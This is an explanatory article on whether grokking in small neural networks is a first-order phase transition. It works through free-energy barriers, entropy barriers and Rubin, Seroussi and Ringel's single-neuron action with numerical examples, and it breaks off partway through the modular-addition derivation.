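# Is grokking a first-order phase transition? The dispute over an entropy barrier

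## What are grokking, a first-order phase transition and an entropy barrier?

Grokking is an abrupt rise in a neural network's performance on unseen test examples, long after its performance on the training examples has become near perfect. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported it in small networks learning tables of arithmetic. The delay is odd because a network that already answers every training question correctly would seem to have nothing more to learn from them. The abrupt rise also resembles a phase transition in physics, such as freezing, and several groups have asked whether the resemblance is exact.

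Two papers reach different conclusions about whether grokking is a first-order phase transition. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived a first-order transition (freezing is one) in two small networks, one learning a cubic polynomial and the other learning addition with remainders, and argued that grokking results from it. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, on arithmetic with remainders. They estimated how much of the space of possible weights lies at each level of training loss and test accuracy, and found no bottleneck, or "entropy barrier", between memorising and generalising. They concluded that grokking is not first-order and looks more like the slow settling of a glass. No network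 appears in both papers, and whether their results contradict each other depends on what the physical terms mean.

### Grokking on modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 makes 7, because 120 exceeds 113 by 7. All such sums fill a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. The experimenter trains the network on some of the cells and tests it on the hidden rest, a task Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 8 comes after 7. It can fit the training cells by memorizing each one, which doesn't help with the hidden cells, or by finding the rule.

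Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of this table, about 3,800 sums. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell quickly. Test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training set, then climbed to nearly 100%.

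The gap is wider in the graph Power and colleagues used to introduce grokking, which shows division modulo 97 with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

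The length of the delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On another of their tasks, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when they trained on 25–30% of the table, cutting the data by 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise more or less together. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, also matters, though its role is less clear. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some similar restraint, but Power and colleagues produced their million-step curve without weight decay.

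A network's test score can change more abruptly than the network itself. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that their trained network used, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles by trigonometric identities, and then looked for traces of it in earlier snapshots. The algorithm grew gradually between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of networks, still gives essentially this account. A steep test curve is therefore weak evidence for a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Nanda and colleagues do call the change a "phase transition", but they use the phrase for any abrupt change in behaviour.

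### Free energy and the kinds of transition

Physicists describe a phase transition with a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is a quantity the experimenter sets, such as the temperature of a pan of water, or the noise strength, width or amount of training data for a network. The order parameter is a measured quantity whose value distinguishes the phases, such as the density of the water. The choice of order parameter is less obvious for networks. Rubin and colleagues use a property of single neurons, for instance the overlap between a neuron's weights and the direction that the target function depends on. Zhang and colleagues use test accuracy.

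Which phase wins at temperature T depends on the free energy,

F = E − TS,

where E is the energy and S is the Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the volume of configurations that share a given value of the order parameter. (With Boltzmann's constant set to 1 and natural logarithms, the unit of S is the nat; two nats more means e² ≈ 7.4 times the volume.) The formula comes from counting. In equilibrium, a system at temperature T visits any single configuration with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). If a volume exp(S) of configurations shares one value of the order parameter, that value has total probability proportional to exp(S) × exp(−E/T), which is exp(−F/T). So the state of lowest free energy is the likeliest, and a state can get there by having low energy or by being roomy.

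A configuration of a network is one complete setting of its weights. The energy is the training loss, plus a penalty for large weights if the experimenter uses one, and the temperature is the strength of the random noise in training. This correspondence with physics is exact only when training adds the right sort of noise and runs until it reaches equilibrium. Rubin and colleagues train their networks that way, but ordinary training isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

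Ice has lower energy than water but also lower entropy. Below 0 °C, the energy difference outweighs the difference in the −TS term, so ice has the lower free energy. The −TS term grows with temperature, and above 0 °C it gives water the lower free energy. Melting is a first-order transition because the free energy has two distinct minima, and when the second becomes the lower one, the order parameter jumps from the first to the second. Here the order parameter is the density, which changes by about 9%.

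In a continuous transition the order parameter does not jump, but it still has a singularity. Iron loses its magnetisation gradually as it is heated, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there, which leaves a kink in the curve. The numbering goes back to Paul Ehrenfest, who ranked transitions by the lowest derivative of the thermodynamic potential that is discontinuous. Physicists now call everything above first order "continuous", as *Phase Transitions in Finite Systems using Information Theory* (2007) explains. A crossover has no singularity at all. Steam compressed above 374 °C goes from thin to dense with no point at which it turns into liquid.

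Arguments about grokking tend to go wrong by overlooking that a crossover can be steep. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) therefore separates ruling out a smooth crossover from the later step of determining the transition's order, on the grounds that neither sharp change nor slow dynamics implies any particular order.

### A double well with numbers

Take the free energy

F(m) = K (r m² − 2m³ + m⁴),

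with m as the order parameter, r as the control parameter and the temperature fixed at 1. K stands for the size of the system: in mean-field models, where every part acts equally on every other part, free energy grows in proportion to size. For r above 1.125 the curve has a single minimum, at m = 0. Below that value a second minimum appears, with a hump between the two. For K = 32:

| r | Top of the hump | Second minimum | Lowest minimum |
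|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | m = 0.6, F = 2.76 | m = 0.9, F = 2.33 | m = 0 |
| 1.00 | m = 0.5, F = 2.00 | m = 1.0, F = 0 | tie |
| 0.88 | m = 0.4, F = 1.23 | m = 1.1, F = −4.26 | m = 1.1 |

The minimum at m = 0 always has F = 0. At r = 1 the polynomial factorises into K m²(1 − m)², so the minima at 0 and 1 both have F = 0, with a barrier of K/16 = 2 units between them. At this point the minimum near 1 becomes the lower one, and the equilibrium value of m goes from about 0 to about 1. Grover draws the same sequence for a first-order transition in *lecture 19*, where one minimum becomes two, the two tie, and then the newer one becomes lower.

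At r = 0.88 the state m = 0 is no longer the lowest minimum, but it is still a minimum, and a system there has to climb 1.23 units to leave. Such a state is called metastable. Clean water that stays liquid a few degrees below freezing is an example. If r is lowered slowly without noise, the system stays at m = 0 until r reaches 0, where the well flattens out, and then it falls to m = 1.5. If r is then raised, the system stays in the other well until r = 1.125, where that well vanishes at m = 0.75, and then it drops back to 0. The system follows different curves when r is lowered and when it is raised, which is called hysteresis.

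Hysteresis typically accompanies first-order transitions, but it does not prove that one exists. *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes a model with no thermodynamic transition and no metastable states. The model still shows hysteresis, because it relaxes so slowly that it cannot keep up with changing conditions.

Increasing the size K sharpens the jump. With noise restored, the system at equilibrium divides its time between the wells according to exp(−F). With K = 32, it spends roughly 58% of its time near m = 0 when r = 1.01 and 42% when r = 0.99, so the average of m changes gently. With K = 320, the figures are 96% and 4%. The change becomes a true jump only as K goes to infinity. No finite system has a true jump, because its free energy comes from a finite sum of smooth terms and such a sum is itself smooth, as *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in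 optimization problems* points out. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) describes a careful observer of a finite system, who sees a very steep rise and infers that the discontinuity occurs only in the infinite system.

Every real network is finite, so the claim that a network has a first-order transition is about what happens as width, input size and amount of data grow together in some specified way. Even a very steep curve from one network cannot establish that claim.

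### How long a barrier holds

The other effect of K is on the height of the barrier. At r = 1 the barrier is 2 units for K = 32 and 20 units for K = 320. For a system that slides downhill while noise jostles it, the average time to get over a barrier follows a rule that Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews:

time ≈ C × exp(barrier / temperature).

At temperature 1, a barrier of 2 units multiplies C by 7.4, and a barrier of 20 units multiplies it by 485 million. If C were one training step, a network would need about seven steps to cross the low barrier and 485 million to cross the high one, nearly 500 times as many as in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. A delay of 100,000 steps would correspond to a barrier of about 11.5 units. The factor C depends on how sharply the curve bends at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. In this example, C shrinks tenfold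 when K goes from 32 to 320, but the exponential grows 66-million-fold, so the change in C hardly matters.

The system usually fails to cross the barrier many times before it succeeds, so when the noise is weak, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. About 37% of otherwise identical runs take longer than the average wait, and about 5% take more than three times as long. The final crossing is quick compared with the wait, so a barrier would produce a long plateau followed by a fast change. Grokking shows the same pattern, which helps explain why people looked for a barrier.

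### Energy barriers and entropy barriers

The dispute is about whether the barrier in F comes from energy or entropy, a distinction that did not matter in the double well. With an energy barrier, every route from one state to the other passes through configurations of higher energy, which for a network means higher loss. An entropy barrier is like a narrow door between two large rooms on the same level. The system can cross without its energy rising, but hardly any of its random moves lead through the door.

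Franz and Ritort, in *Glassy Mean-Field Dynamics of the Backgammon model*, combine the two effects in one estimate of the waiting time,

τ ~ (Ωᵢ/Ω_f) exp(ΔE/T),

in which ΔE is the energy barrier and the ratio compares the volume of the region where the system starts with the volume of the smaller region that it has to find. The estimate follows from the escape rule once F is split into its parts. The barrier divided by temperature is ΔE/T minus the change in entropy on the way up, and a loss of entropy turns into a ratio of volumes when it goes into the exponential. A loss of 2 nats lengthens the wait 7.4 times; a loss of 20 nats lengthens it 485 million times.

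Changing the temperature distinguishes energy barriers from entropy barriers. Halving it from T = 1 raises the factor for an energy barrier of 10 units from e¹⁰ (about 22,000) to e²⁰ (about 485 million), but leaves the entropy factor unchanged. Without noise (T = 0), a system cannot cross an energy barrier, but the models with entropy barriers in *Glassy dynamics of kinetically constrained models* keep relaxing, because a downhill direction still exists and they eventually find it.

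A free-energy barrier is a rise in F, which can happen because energy rises, volume shrinks, or both. Growth in volume can also cancel a rise in energy. For example, a route that climbs 5 units of energy while its volume grows by 5 nats has no free-energy barrier at T = 1. A route without an entropy barrier can still have a free-energy barrier, because its energy may rise. But if the loss never rises along a route and the volume never shrinks, F cannot rise along it at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues rely on this inference.

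### Two kinds of jump, and two meanings of S

The original graphs of grokking plot test accuracy against training time for one network trained at fixed settings, and the accuracy rises sharply late in the run. A graph of a phase transition has a control parameter on the horizontal axis instead of time, and each point represents a system in equilibrium at one value of that parameter. Rubin and colleagues say explicitly that they study grokking in this equilibrium sense, driven by sample size, noise or width.

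The double well shows how one jump could lead to the other. With r held at 0.88 and K = 320, a system that starts at m = 0 stays behind a barrier of 12.3 units for roughly 220,000 times the factor C, then drops quickly into the better well. This is a late, sudden change at fixed settings. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a mechanism of this kind, with an energy barrier in the loss. If the same system starts at m = 1.1, however, nothing sudden happens during the run, although the transition at r = 1 is still there. A late jump can also occur without a barrier, if a network drifts slowly down a gentle slope and its test accuracy changes only near the bottom. The gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues measured looks more like this, at least on the surface. Inferring either graph from the other therefore requires a separate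 argument about where training starts and what holds it there.

Zhang and colleagues use S for the Boltzmann entropy, ln V, so a high S means a large volume V. Rubin and colleagues use S for the action, the negative logarithm of the probability of a neuron's weights (up to a constant), so a high S means an improbable state. Because probability is proportional to exp(−F/T), the action for an order parameter is its free energy divided by the temperature, again up to a constant. A hump between two dips in Rubin and colleagues' S is therefore a free-energy barrier, while an entropy barrier in Zhang and colleagues' map would be a dip in S between two humps.

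## How did Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derive a first-order transition?

Rubin and colleagues calculated the action of a single neuron in a trained network. This reduces the network in their main experiment, which has about 106,000 weights, to a curve in one variable, much like the double well above. When the training noise falls to a threshold, new minima on this curve become as low as the old one, and some neurons settle there. Both layers of the network learn, unlike in most earlier analytic work on grokking as a phase transition, where only one did. The network can therefore form its own internal representation of the task, a process called feature learning.

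### The teacher and the student

In a teacher–student model, a fixed function (the teacher) labels the examples and a network (the student) learns from them, so the theorist knows exactly what there is to learn. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The teacher depends only on z = w\*·x, the component of x along one direction w\* of length 1:

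y = z + ε(z³ − 3z).

Subtracting 3z from the cube makes the second term uncorrelated with the first, so the network can learn the linear part without any of the cubic part. The main experiment uses ε = −0.3, which gives y = 1.9z − 0.3z³. The cubic part then accounts for about 35% of the variance of y.

The student has one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ erf(wᵢ·x).

Neuron i has an input vector wᵢ of d numbers and one output weight aᵢ. The error function, erf, is S-shaped, nearly straight around zero and flat at −1 and 1 further out. The student's initial weights contain no information about w\*. The student must learn this one direction in d-dimensional space, and a neuron has learned it when its overlap with the teacher, Φ = wᵢ·w\*, is large.

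### Noisy training as Bayesian inference

The theory doesn't follow training step by step. It describes networks whose noisy training has reached equilibrium. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, set out why this makes the problem tractable. Each step of such training (Langevin dynamics) moves the weights downhill on the loss over the whole training set, applies weight decay of strength γ, and adds a random kick whose size depends on a temperature T. If the steps are small and the run is long, the probability of finding the weights at θ settles to

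P(θ) ∝ exp(−γ|θ|²/2T) × exp(−L/T),

where L is the loss. This is the rule exp(−E/T) again, but it is also Bayes' rule. The first factor is a prior: before any data, each weight has a normal distribution with variance T/γ. If L is the sum of squared errors, the second factor is the likelihood of the labels, on the assumption that each label contains normal noise of variance σ² = T/2. Their product, once normalised, is the Bayesian posterior.

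So σ² measures both the noise in training and the error allowed in fitting the labels. Lowering σ² makes the network fit them more closely. Rubin and colleagues set the weight decay separately for each layer, so that without data each component of wᵢ would have variance σ_w²/d and each output weight would have variance σ_a²/N.

*Lecture notes* (2026), a text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, points out that a posterior describes a population of trained networks. One can sample it by training many networks from different starting points, or by taking snapshots of one network after it has reached equilibrium. Ordinary training differs in its noise, which comes from the random choice of examples at each step. Naveh and colleagues note that this noise depends on the current weights, varies in strength with direction and is correlated over time.

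It is an empirical question whether even Langevin training reaches equilibrium in a reasonable time. Naveh and colleagues give indirect evidence that it does. Formulas that assume equilibrium accurately predict the outputs of real networks, and outputs become uncorrelated with their earlier values much faster than weights do. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, also report good support for equilibrium in outputs and in the inputs to individual neurons, but they list "possible entropy barriers" among the things that could slow it down. The phase-transition claim is harder to support in this way than a claim about outputs, because it concerns how neurons' weights are distributed between separate minima.

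### From a whole network to one neuron

Each neuron's best weights depend on what the other neurons contribute to the output, so all 106,000 weights depend on one another in the posterior. Rubin and colleagues first remove this dependence with a mean-field approximation, which they took from the adaptive-kernel method of Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021). When there are many neurons and each has only a small effect, their combined effect barely fluctuates, so the approximation replaces it with its average.

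Two averages then carry all the information between the input and output layers. One is the discrepancy, the difference between the target and the mean output f̄ of the trained networks, divided by the noise:

t̄(x) = (y(x) − f̄(x))/σ².

The other is the kernel Q(x, x′), which measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to two inputs. It is σ_a² times the average, over neurons, of erf(w·x) erf(w·x′). Given these two quantities, the neurons become independent draws from a single distribution p(w), whose action is

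S(w) = d|w|²/2σ_w² − (σ_a²/2N) [Σ t̄(x) erf(w·x)]²,

with the sum running over the training examples. The first term comes from the prior and makes large weights improbable. The sum in the second term measures how well the neuron's response matches the error that remains. A good match lowers the action and so raises the probability of those weights. The sum appears squared because the output weight can have either sign, so a neuron that responds in exactly the wrong way is as useful as one that responds in the right way.

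The discrepancy in this formula is still unknown because it depends on the network's mean output, which has yet to be calculated. Given a guess for the discrepancy, the action determines the distribution of the neurons, and averaging over that distribution gives the kernel, Q. A standard formula then gives the mean output, f̄ = Q(Q + σ²I)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting f̄ from the target gives a new discrepancy. The theory's prediction is a solution in which the new discrepancy equals the guessed one.

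In the usual infinite-width limit, the second term of the action vanishes, so the neurons keep their prior distribution and the kernel never changes. The network is then equivalent to a Gaussian process, a statistical method with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Any feature learning therefore comes from the second term.

The loop still involves whole functions and d-dimensional vectors, and two further simplifications reduce it to a few numbers. With enough data, the sums over training examples become averages over all possible inputs. In that case the discrepancy has only two parts, matching the two parts of the target:

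y − f̄ = b z + c(z³ − 3z).

The number b is 1 when the network has learned none of the linear part and 0 when it has learned all of it. Similarly, c goes from ε to 0. Rubin and colleagues also simplify w. Its components perpendicular to the teacher's direction are numerous and small, so their total squared length hardly varies when d is large. Rubin and colleagues replace that squared length with its average, σ_w², which leaves only the overlap Φ.

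### The action and the effective interaction

With D = 1 + 2(σ_w² + Φ²), the action of a neuron becomes

S(Φ) = d [ Φ²/2σ_w² − (2u/π)(Φ²/D)(b − 2cΦ²/D)² ],

where

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

Rubin and colleagues call u the effective interaction. It sets the weight of the second term, which pulls neurons towards the teacher, relative to the first, which holds them near zero. Doubling the number of examples n, or halving the noise σ², multiplies u by four. Widening the network with σ_a² held fixed lowers u, which is why the infinitely wide network learns no features.

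In the main experiment, d = 150 and σ_w² = 0.5, so Φ has a standard deviation of only 0.058 under the prior. An overlap of 1 is 17 standard deviations out and has an action of 150 nats, so without data virtually no neuron would have it. At u = 30.2, the second term subtracts about 721(b − c/2)² nats from this action at Φ = 1. If the network has learned none of the cubic part, c = −0.3 and the two terms cancel when b is about 0.31. A neuron aligned with the teacher is then as probable as one with no overlap, even though the network has already learned about 69% of the linear part.

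The cubic part makes this possible, and its sign matters. A neuron aligned with the teacher responds in proportion to z at first and then levels off. The target with ε = −0.3 also bends below a straight line as z grows, so the same neuron reduces both the linear and the cubic error. It does this better as Φ grows, because the erf bends noticeably only when the overlap is large. In the formula, a negative c makes the bracket grow with Φ. With c = +0.3 and the same b, the second term would subtract only about 18 nats at Φ = 1, far too little to offset 150.

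For ε = −0.3, Rubin and colleagues put the critical value of u at about 30.2. Below that value, the lowest minimum is at Φ = 0. At the critical value, two more minima, roughly at Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become equally low. Because these minima are distinct from the one at Φ = 0, they classify the transition as first-order. They write the critical value as a function of ε alone, but b and c also depend on the amount of data and noise, so 30.2 is best read as the value for this experiment's settings.

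### Three phases and the droplets

As u rises, the theory passes through three phases. In the first, which Rubin and colleagues call Gaussian feature learning, the action has its only global minimum at Φ = 0, and the overlaps form a single bell curve around it. The network is already learning features, because the second term makes the bell curve wider in the teacher's direction than it would be under the prior, but no neurons form a separate group. In the second, the mixed phase, the minima near ±1 are as low as the one at 0. Each neuron may then belong to the bell curve around zero or to one of two groups that have specialised in the teacher's direction. In the last phase, only the outer minima matter, and nearly every neuron has specialised.

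The paper calls the specialised neurons "droplets", after the way vapour condenses. When a piston compresses vapour at a fixed temperature, the pressure rises until liquid is as favourable as vapour, and droplets appear. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and the liquid would no longer be favourable. So only a fraction condenses, just enough to keep the two states in balance, and the mixture persists over a range of volumes until no vapour is left. (Droplets of water have a location and a surface. The neurons have neither, since each interacts equally with all the others.)

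In the network, the discrepancy provides the same kind of feedback. The error favours specialisation, and specialised neurons then reduce the error. They do this very efficiently, since by the formulas in the paper's appendix one neuron with Φ = 1 contributes as much to the linear part of the kernel as 150 neurons with overlaps of the size the prior gives. For the cubic part the ratio is over 200,000, so the infinitely wide network learns almost none of that part from the same data.

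Because d multiplies the whole action, the feedback is also sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. In the example above, lowering b from 0.31 to 0.30 with c fixed raises the action at Φ = 1 by about 6.5 nats and makes aligned neurons more than 600 times rarer. As neurons specialise, the discrepancy falls and the outer minima rise, which makes further specialisation less likely. The system therefore settles where the central and outer minima have equal action. Reducing the noise further strengthens the pull towards the outer minima, so more neurons specialise until the minima are equal again at a smaller discrepancy. This continues over an interval of u, until the central minimum no longer holds a share of the neurons.

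The fraction of specialised neurons grows from zero at the threshold, so the network's mean output should change direction there without jumping. The overlap of an individual neuron does jump, and lies near 0 or near ±1 but hardly ever in between. Similarly, when water condenses in a cylinder, the average density changes smoothly with volume, though each bit of water is either vapour or liquid. "First-order" therefore describes single neurons, and a network-wide order parameter such as test accuracy need not jump at this transition.

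The paper is slightly inconsistent about which phase corresponds to grokking. Its abstract places the mixed phase after grokking, but its introduction places it during grokking, with all the weights specialised afterwards.

### Three approximations

Rubin and colleagues present their results as four "claims", which they support with a physicist's derivation rather than formal proofs. The derivation uses three approximations, each exact in some limit.

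| Approximation | What it does | When it becomes exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field decoupling | replaces the combined effect of the other neurons with its average | N → ∞, with output weights and noise reduced by a growing factor χ |
| Continuum limit | replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs | n → ∞ with n/σ² fixed |
| Saddle point | replaces p(Φ) with bell curves around the lowest minima | d → ∞ |

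The factor χ in the first row divides both σ_a² and σ². This scaling preserves feature learning in wide networks, where it would otherwise fade. Ringel and colleagues estimate that the decoupling introduces an error of order 1/χ.

To take all the limits at once, Rubin and colleagues multiply the width N by β, the dimension d by √β, the number of examples n by α, the variance σ_a² by 1/√β and the noise σ² by α/β. These changes cancel in u and leave the bracket in the action unchanged, so only the factor d in front of it grows. Raising β makes the decoupling and saddle-point approximations more accurate, and raising α does the same for the continuum approximation. But raising α also increases the noise, while raising β reduces it, which is why α must grow faster than √β.

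The continuum limit removes the difference between training examples and new ones, so the derivation contains no delay between fitting and generalising. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel examine that delay in separate runs on small datasets.

The formula for S(Φ) also has a limited range, because the derivation supports it only up to the critical value of u. Rubin and colleagues extend it slightly beyond that value with a heuristic argument that the discrepancy changes too little there to matter. In the teacher–student model, the onset of the mixed phase is therefore better supported than its later course. They calculated the passage through all three phases only in their other model, modular addition, where the equations are simpler.

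### The experiment

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, using 50 random datasets and at least four networks per dataset. Each run lasted 360,000 passes through the data. The base size was N = 700, n = 3,000 and d = 150. They scaled it with α = β, which leaves the noise σ² unchanged and implies the following sizes:

| α = β | Width N | Dimension d | Examples n |
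|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | about 88 | about 53 | 375 |
| 1/2 | 350 | about 106 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 700 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,400 | about 212 | 6,000 |

They varied the noise and compared the networks' average output on 3,000 test points with the linear and cubic parts of the target. At high noise the networks learned hardly any of the cubic part. As the noise fell, the cubic part of their output began to rise near σ² = 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger networks. At the base size, σ² = 0.18 corresponds to u = 30.2, the predicted critical value.

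For the neurons, they pooled the overlaps from all the networks (140,000 at the base size) and took the negative logarithm of the histogram to measure the action directly. Before the transition, the measured curve followed the theoretical one, and the agreement extended to rarer overlaps as the size increased. After the transition, overlaps near 1 had a clearly non-zero probability. These droplets are the best evidence in the paper, because a gradual widening of a single bell curve would not produce a separate group of neurons where the theory predicted one.

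The evidence for the exact location and sharpness of the transition is weaker. The appendix lists five noise levels, σ² = 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, which correspond to values of u of about 98, 44, 24, 16 and 11. The data therefore place the transition somewhere between σ² = 0.15 and 0.2, which is consistent with the figure of 0.18 but does not establish it. The factor that sharpens the transition, d, also grows only fourfold from the smallest networks to the largest. A first-order transition would produce a curve that steepens over that range, but a steep crossover could look similar.

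Theory and data disagree most visibly near the transition, in the measured cubic part. Rubin and colleagues attribute this to the system's finite size, and add that the cubic part is so small there that any deviation looks large. The finite-size explanation is reasonable, since the theory describes an infinite system. The histograms contain 140,000 overlaps, so they cannot show values much rarer than one in 140,000, which is about 12 nats above the most common values in negative log probability. The experiments cover only the first phase and the start of the mixed phase, not the phase in which every neuron has specialised.

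### Learning a cubic from 3,000 examples

The networks learned part of the cubic term from 3,000 examples, but Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000. Their estimate follows from the symmetry of the infinitely wide network's kernel, which has no preferred direction and so treats all cubic patterns in the input alike. The number of independent cubic patterns grows as d³ and is about 574,000 for d = 150. Picking out the right one takes a comparable number of examples. There are only 150 linear patterns, so the linear part of the target is far easier to learn.

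A finite network can use the easy linear part of the target to learn the hard cubic part. The linear error pulls neurons towards w\*, and once a neuron points that way, its erf also produces a cubic response in the same direction, so the network doesn't have to search among the 574,000 cubic patterns. Rubin and colleagues call this "assisted learning". They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d instead of d³.

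Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel don't claim to have proved that the number of examples, n, can stay proportional to d. Their theory shows only that a value of n/σ² proportional to d is enough. In the continuum limit, n enters the equations only through this ratio, so less noise has the same effect as more data. For n itself to stay proportional to d, α would have to grow no faster than √β, and the corrections to the continuum limit would then stop shrinking. Known formulas for these corrections in simpler settings suggest that they would level off at a value that can be made as small as desired. The experiment doesn't resolve the question either, because n grew as d², rising sixteenfold from the smallest networks to the largest while d rose fourfold.

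Ringel and colleagues later found support for the general idea in a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to successive patches of the input. In both their theory and their experiments, the network learns its target from a number of examples proportional to d^(3/4), whereas in the infinite-width limit it would need a number proportional to d. For fully connected networks like the student here, they say that the adaptive-kernel method accurately predicts such reductions in the number of examples when χ is large and the target is weakly nonlinear. It is unclear whether a target with a third of its variance in the cubic term counts as weakly nonlinear.

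## How high is the barrier in their two models?

An equilibrium theory can show that a transition is first-order without showing how long a network would wait at it, because the wait depends on the height of the barrier between the two minima. Rubin and colleagues plot the action but do not state that height for either of their models. Calculating it from their formulas and settings gives about 1.5 nats for the cubic teacher and about 10,000 nats for modular addition.

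### The cubic teacher

In the experiment σ_w² = 0.5, which simplifies the action of a neuron. With q = Φ²/(1 + Φ²), it becomes

S/d = Φ² − (u/π) q (b − cq)².

At the predicted transition, u = 30.2. The network has learned almost none of the cubic part of the target by then, so c = −0.3. The paper does not state b, the unlearned share of the linear part, but the minima are equally deep only when b is about 0.295. If all the neurons sit in the bell curve around zero, the self-consistency loop closes at nearly the same value, b ≈ 0.294, in the limit of large d.

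With b = 0.295 and d = 150, the action is as follows:

| Overlap Φ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (nats) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.2 |

The outer minimum is at 0.72, whereas the paper puts it "roughly" at 1. Because it is below 1, the minima tie at a slightly lower b than 0.31, the value at which an overlap of exactly 1 breaks even. The outer minimum should move outwards as the noise falls further. Extending the formula to σ² = 0.15 puts the minimum near 0.8 and the barrier at roughly 3 nats, though the derivation no longer strictly supports the formula there.

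The top of the barrier is at 0.0100d, or 1.5 nats at d = 150. Because e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, an overlap at the top is only 4.5 times rarer than an overlap of zero. So at the onset of the transition, the specialised neurons are not cleanly separated from the rest. The histogram should have a shallow dip between the two groups, and a neuron can drift across it.

The barrier's height is proportional to the input dimension d, so it ranged from about 0.5 nats in the smallest networks of the experiment to 2.1 nats in the largest. A barrier of 11.5 nats, enough for a delay of 100,000 steps, would require an input dimension of about 1,150. Under the scaling that Rubin and colleagues used, that network would have about 41,000 hidden neurons, compared with 1,400 in their largest network. The theory correctly predicts that the barrier becomes insurmountable as d goes to infinity, but the networks in the experiment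 were far from that limit.

### The modular-addition network

Rubin and colleagues took their second model from Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, who designed it as a minimal network that groks. The task is addition modulo a prime P. The input is a list of 2P numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the first number, n, and another marking the second number, m. Each hidden neuron therefore adds one weight for n to one weight for m, and then squares the result:

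(wₙ + vₘ)² = wₙ² + vₘ² + 2wₙvₘ.

Only the last term depends on n and m jointly, so only that term can help with addition. Suppose the weights are waves, with wₙ = cos(2πkn/P) and vₘ = cos(2πkm/P) for some whole-number frequency k. The product of two cosines contains the cosine of the summed angles, cos(2πk(n + m)/P), which depends only on n + m modulo P. The output layer then combines many such waves so that they reinforce at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Gromov wrote down weights of this form that solve the task, and found that training produces weights close to them.

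For this task, Rubin and colleagues solved the equations of their theory numerically instead of training networks. They used P = 401 and N = 1,000 hidden neurons, and compared the result with Gromov's. Their calculation uses all 160,801 cells of the addition table, so none are held out to test generalisation. The remaining error, which they call a test error, is therefore also the training error.

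Using the whole table preserves two symmetries. First, if n goes up by some amount and m by another, the answer goes up by the sum of the two. The kernel therefore acts separately on each pair of waves, one in n and one in m. Second, if both numbers are multiplied by the same non-zero constant, so is the answer. When P is prime, such a multiplication can turn any non-zero frequency into any other, so all the frequencies in the target are equally hard for the network to learn. A single number, a, then describes everything that remains to be learned. It is −1 when the network has learned nothing and 0 when it has learned the whole table, and the action depends on a only through its square.

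An infinitely wide network has a further symmetry. Its kernel does not change if n and m are multiplied by different constants, so it treats all (P − 1)² = 160,000 pairs of non-zero frequencies alike. The target uses only the 400 pairs with matching frequencies. Rubin and colleagues conclude that this network needs a number of examples of order P², which is essentially the whole table. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about ordinary gradient descent. Early in training, while it still behaves like a fixed kernel, a model that treats the number symbols interchangeably cannot reach a small error unless it sees at least a constant fraction of the table.

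### Deriving the second barrier

The order parameter in this model is the strength of one frequency in one neuron. Let Φ be the squared amplitude of frequency k in the weights for n, and Ψ the same for m. The weight decay contributes (Φ + Ψ)/2 to the action, and the data contribute −UΦΨ, because only the product of the two waves helps. Here

U = ua², with u = 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴).

With only these two terms, the product would outgrow the weight decay at large amplitudes, the action would fall without limit, and the probabilities could not add up to 1. So Rubin and colleagues include a penalty, (γ/6)(Φ³ + Ψ³), which grows as the sixth power of the amplitudes. They chose this form for simplicity, since it keeps the frequencies independent of one another. They report that a more natural penalty, on the sixth powers of the weights themselves, gave qualitatively similar results in an approximate treatment.

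The minima occur where Φ = Ψ. For one frequency the action is then P times

Φ − UΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³.

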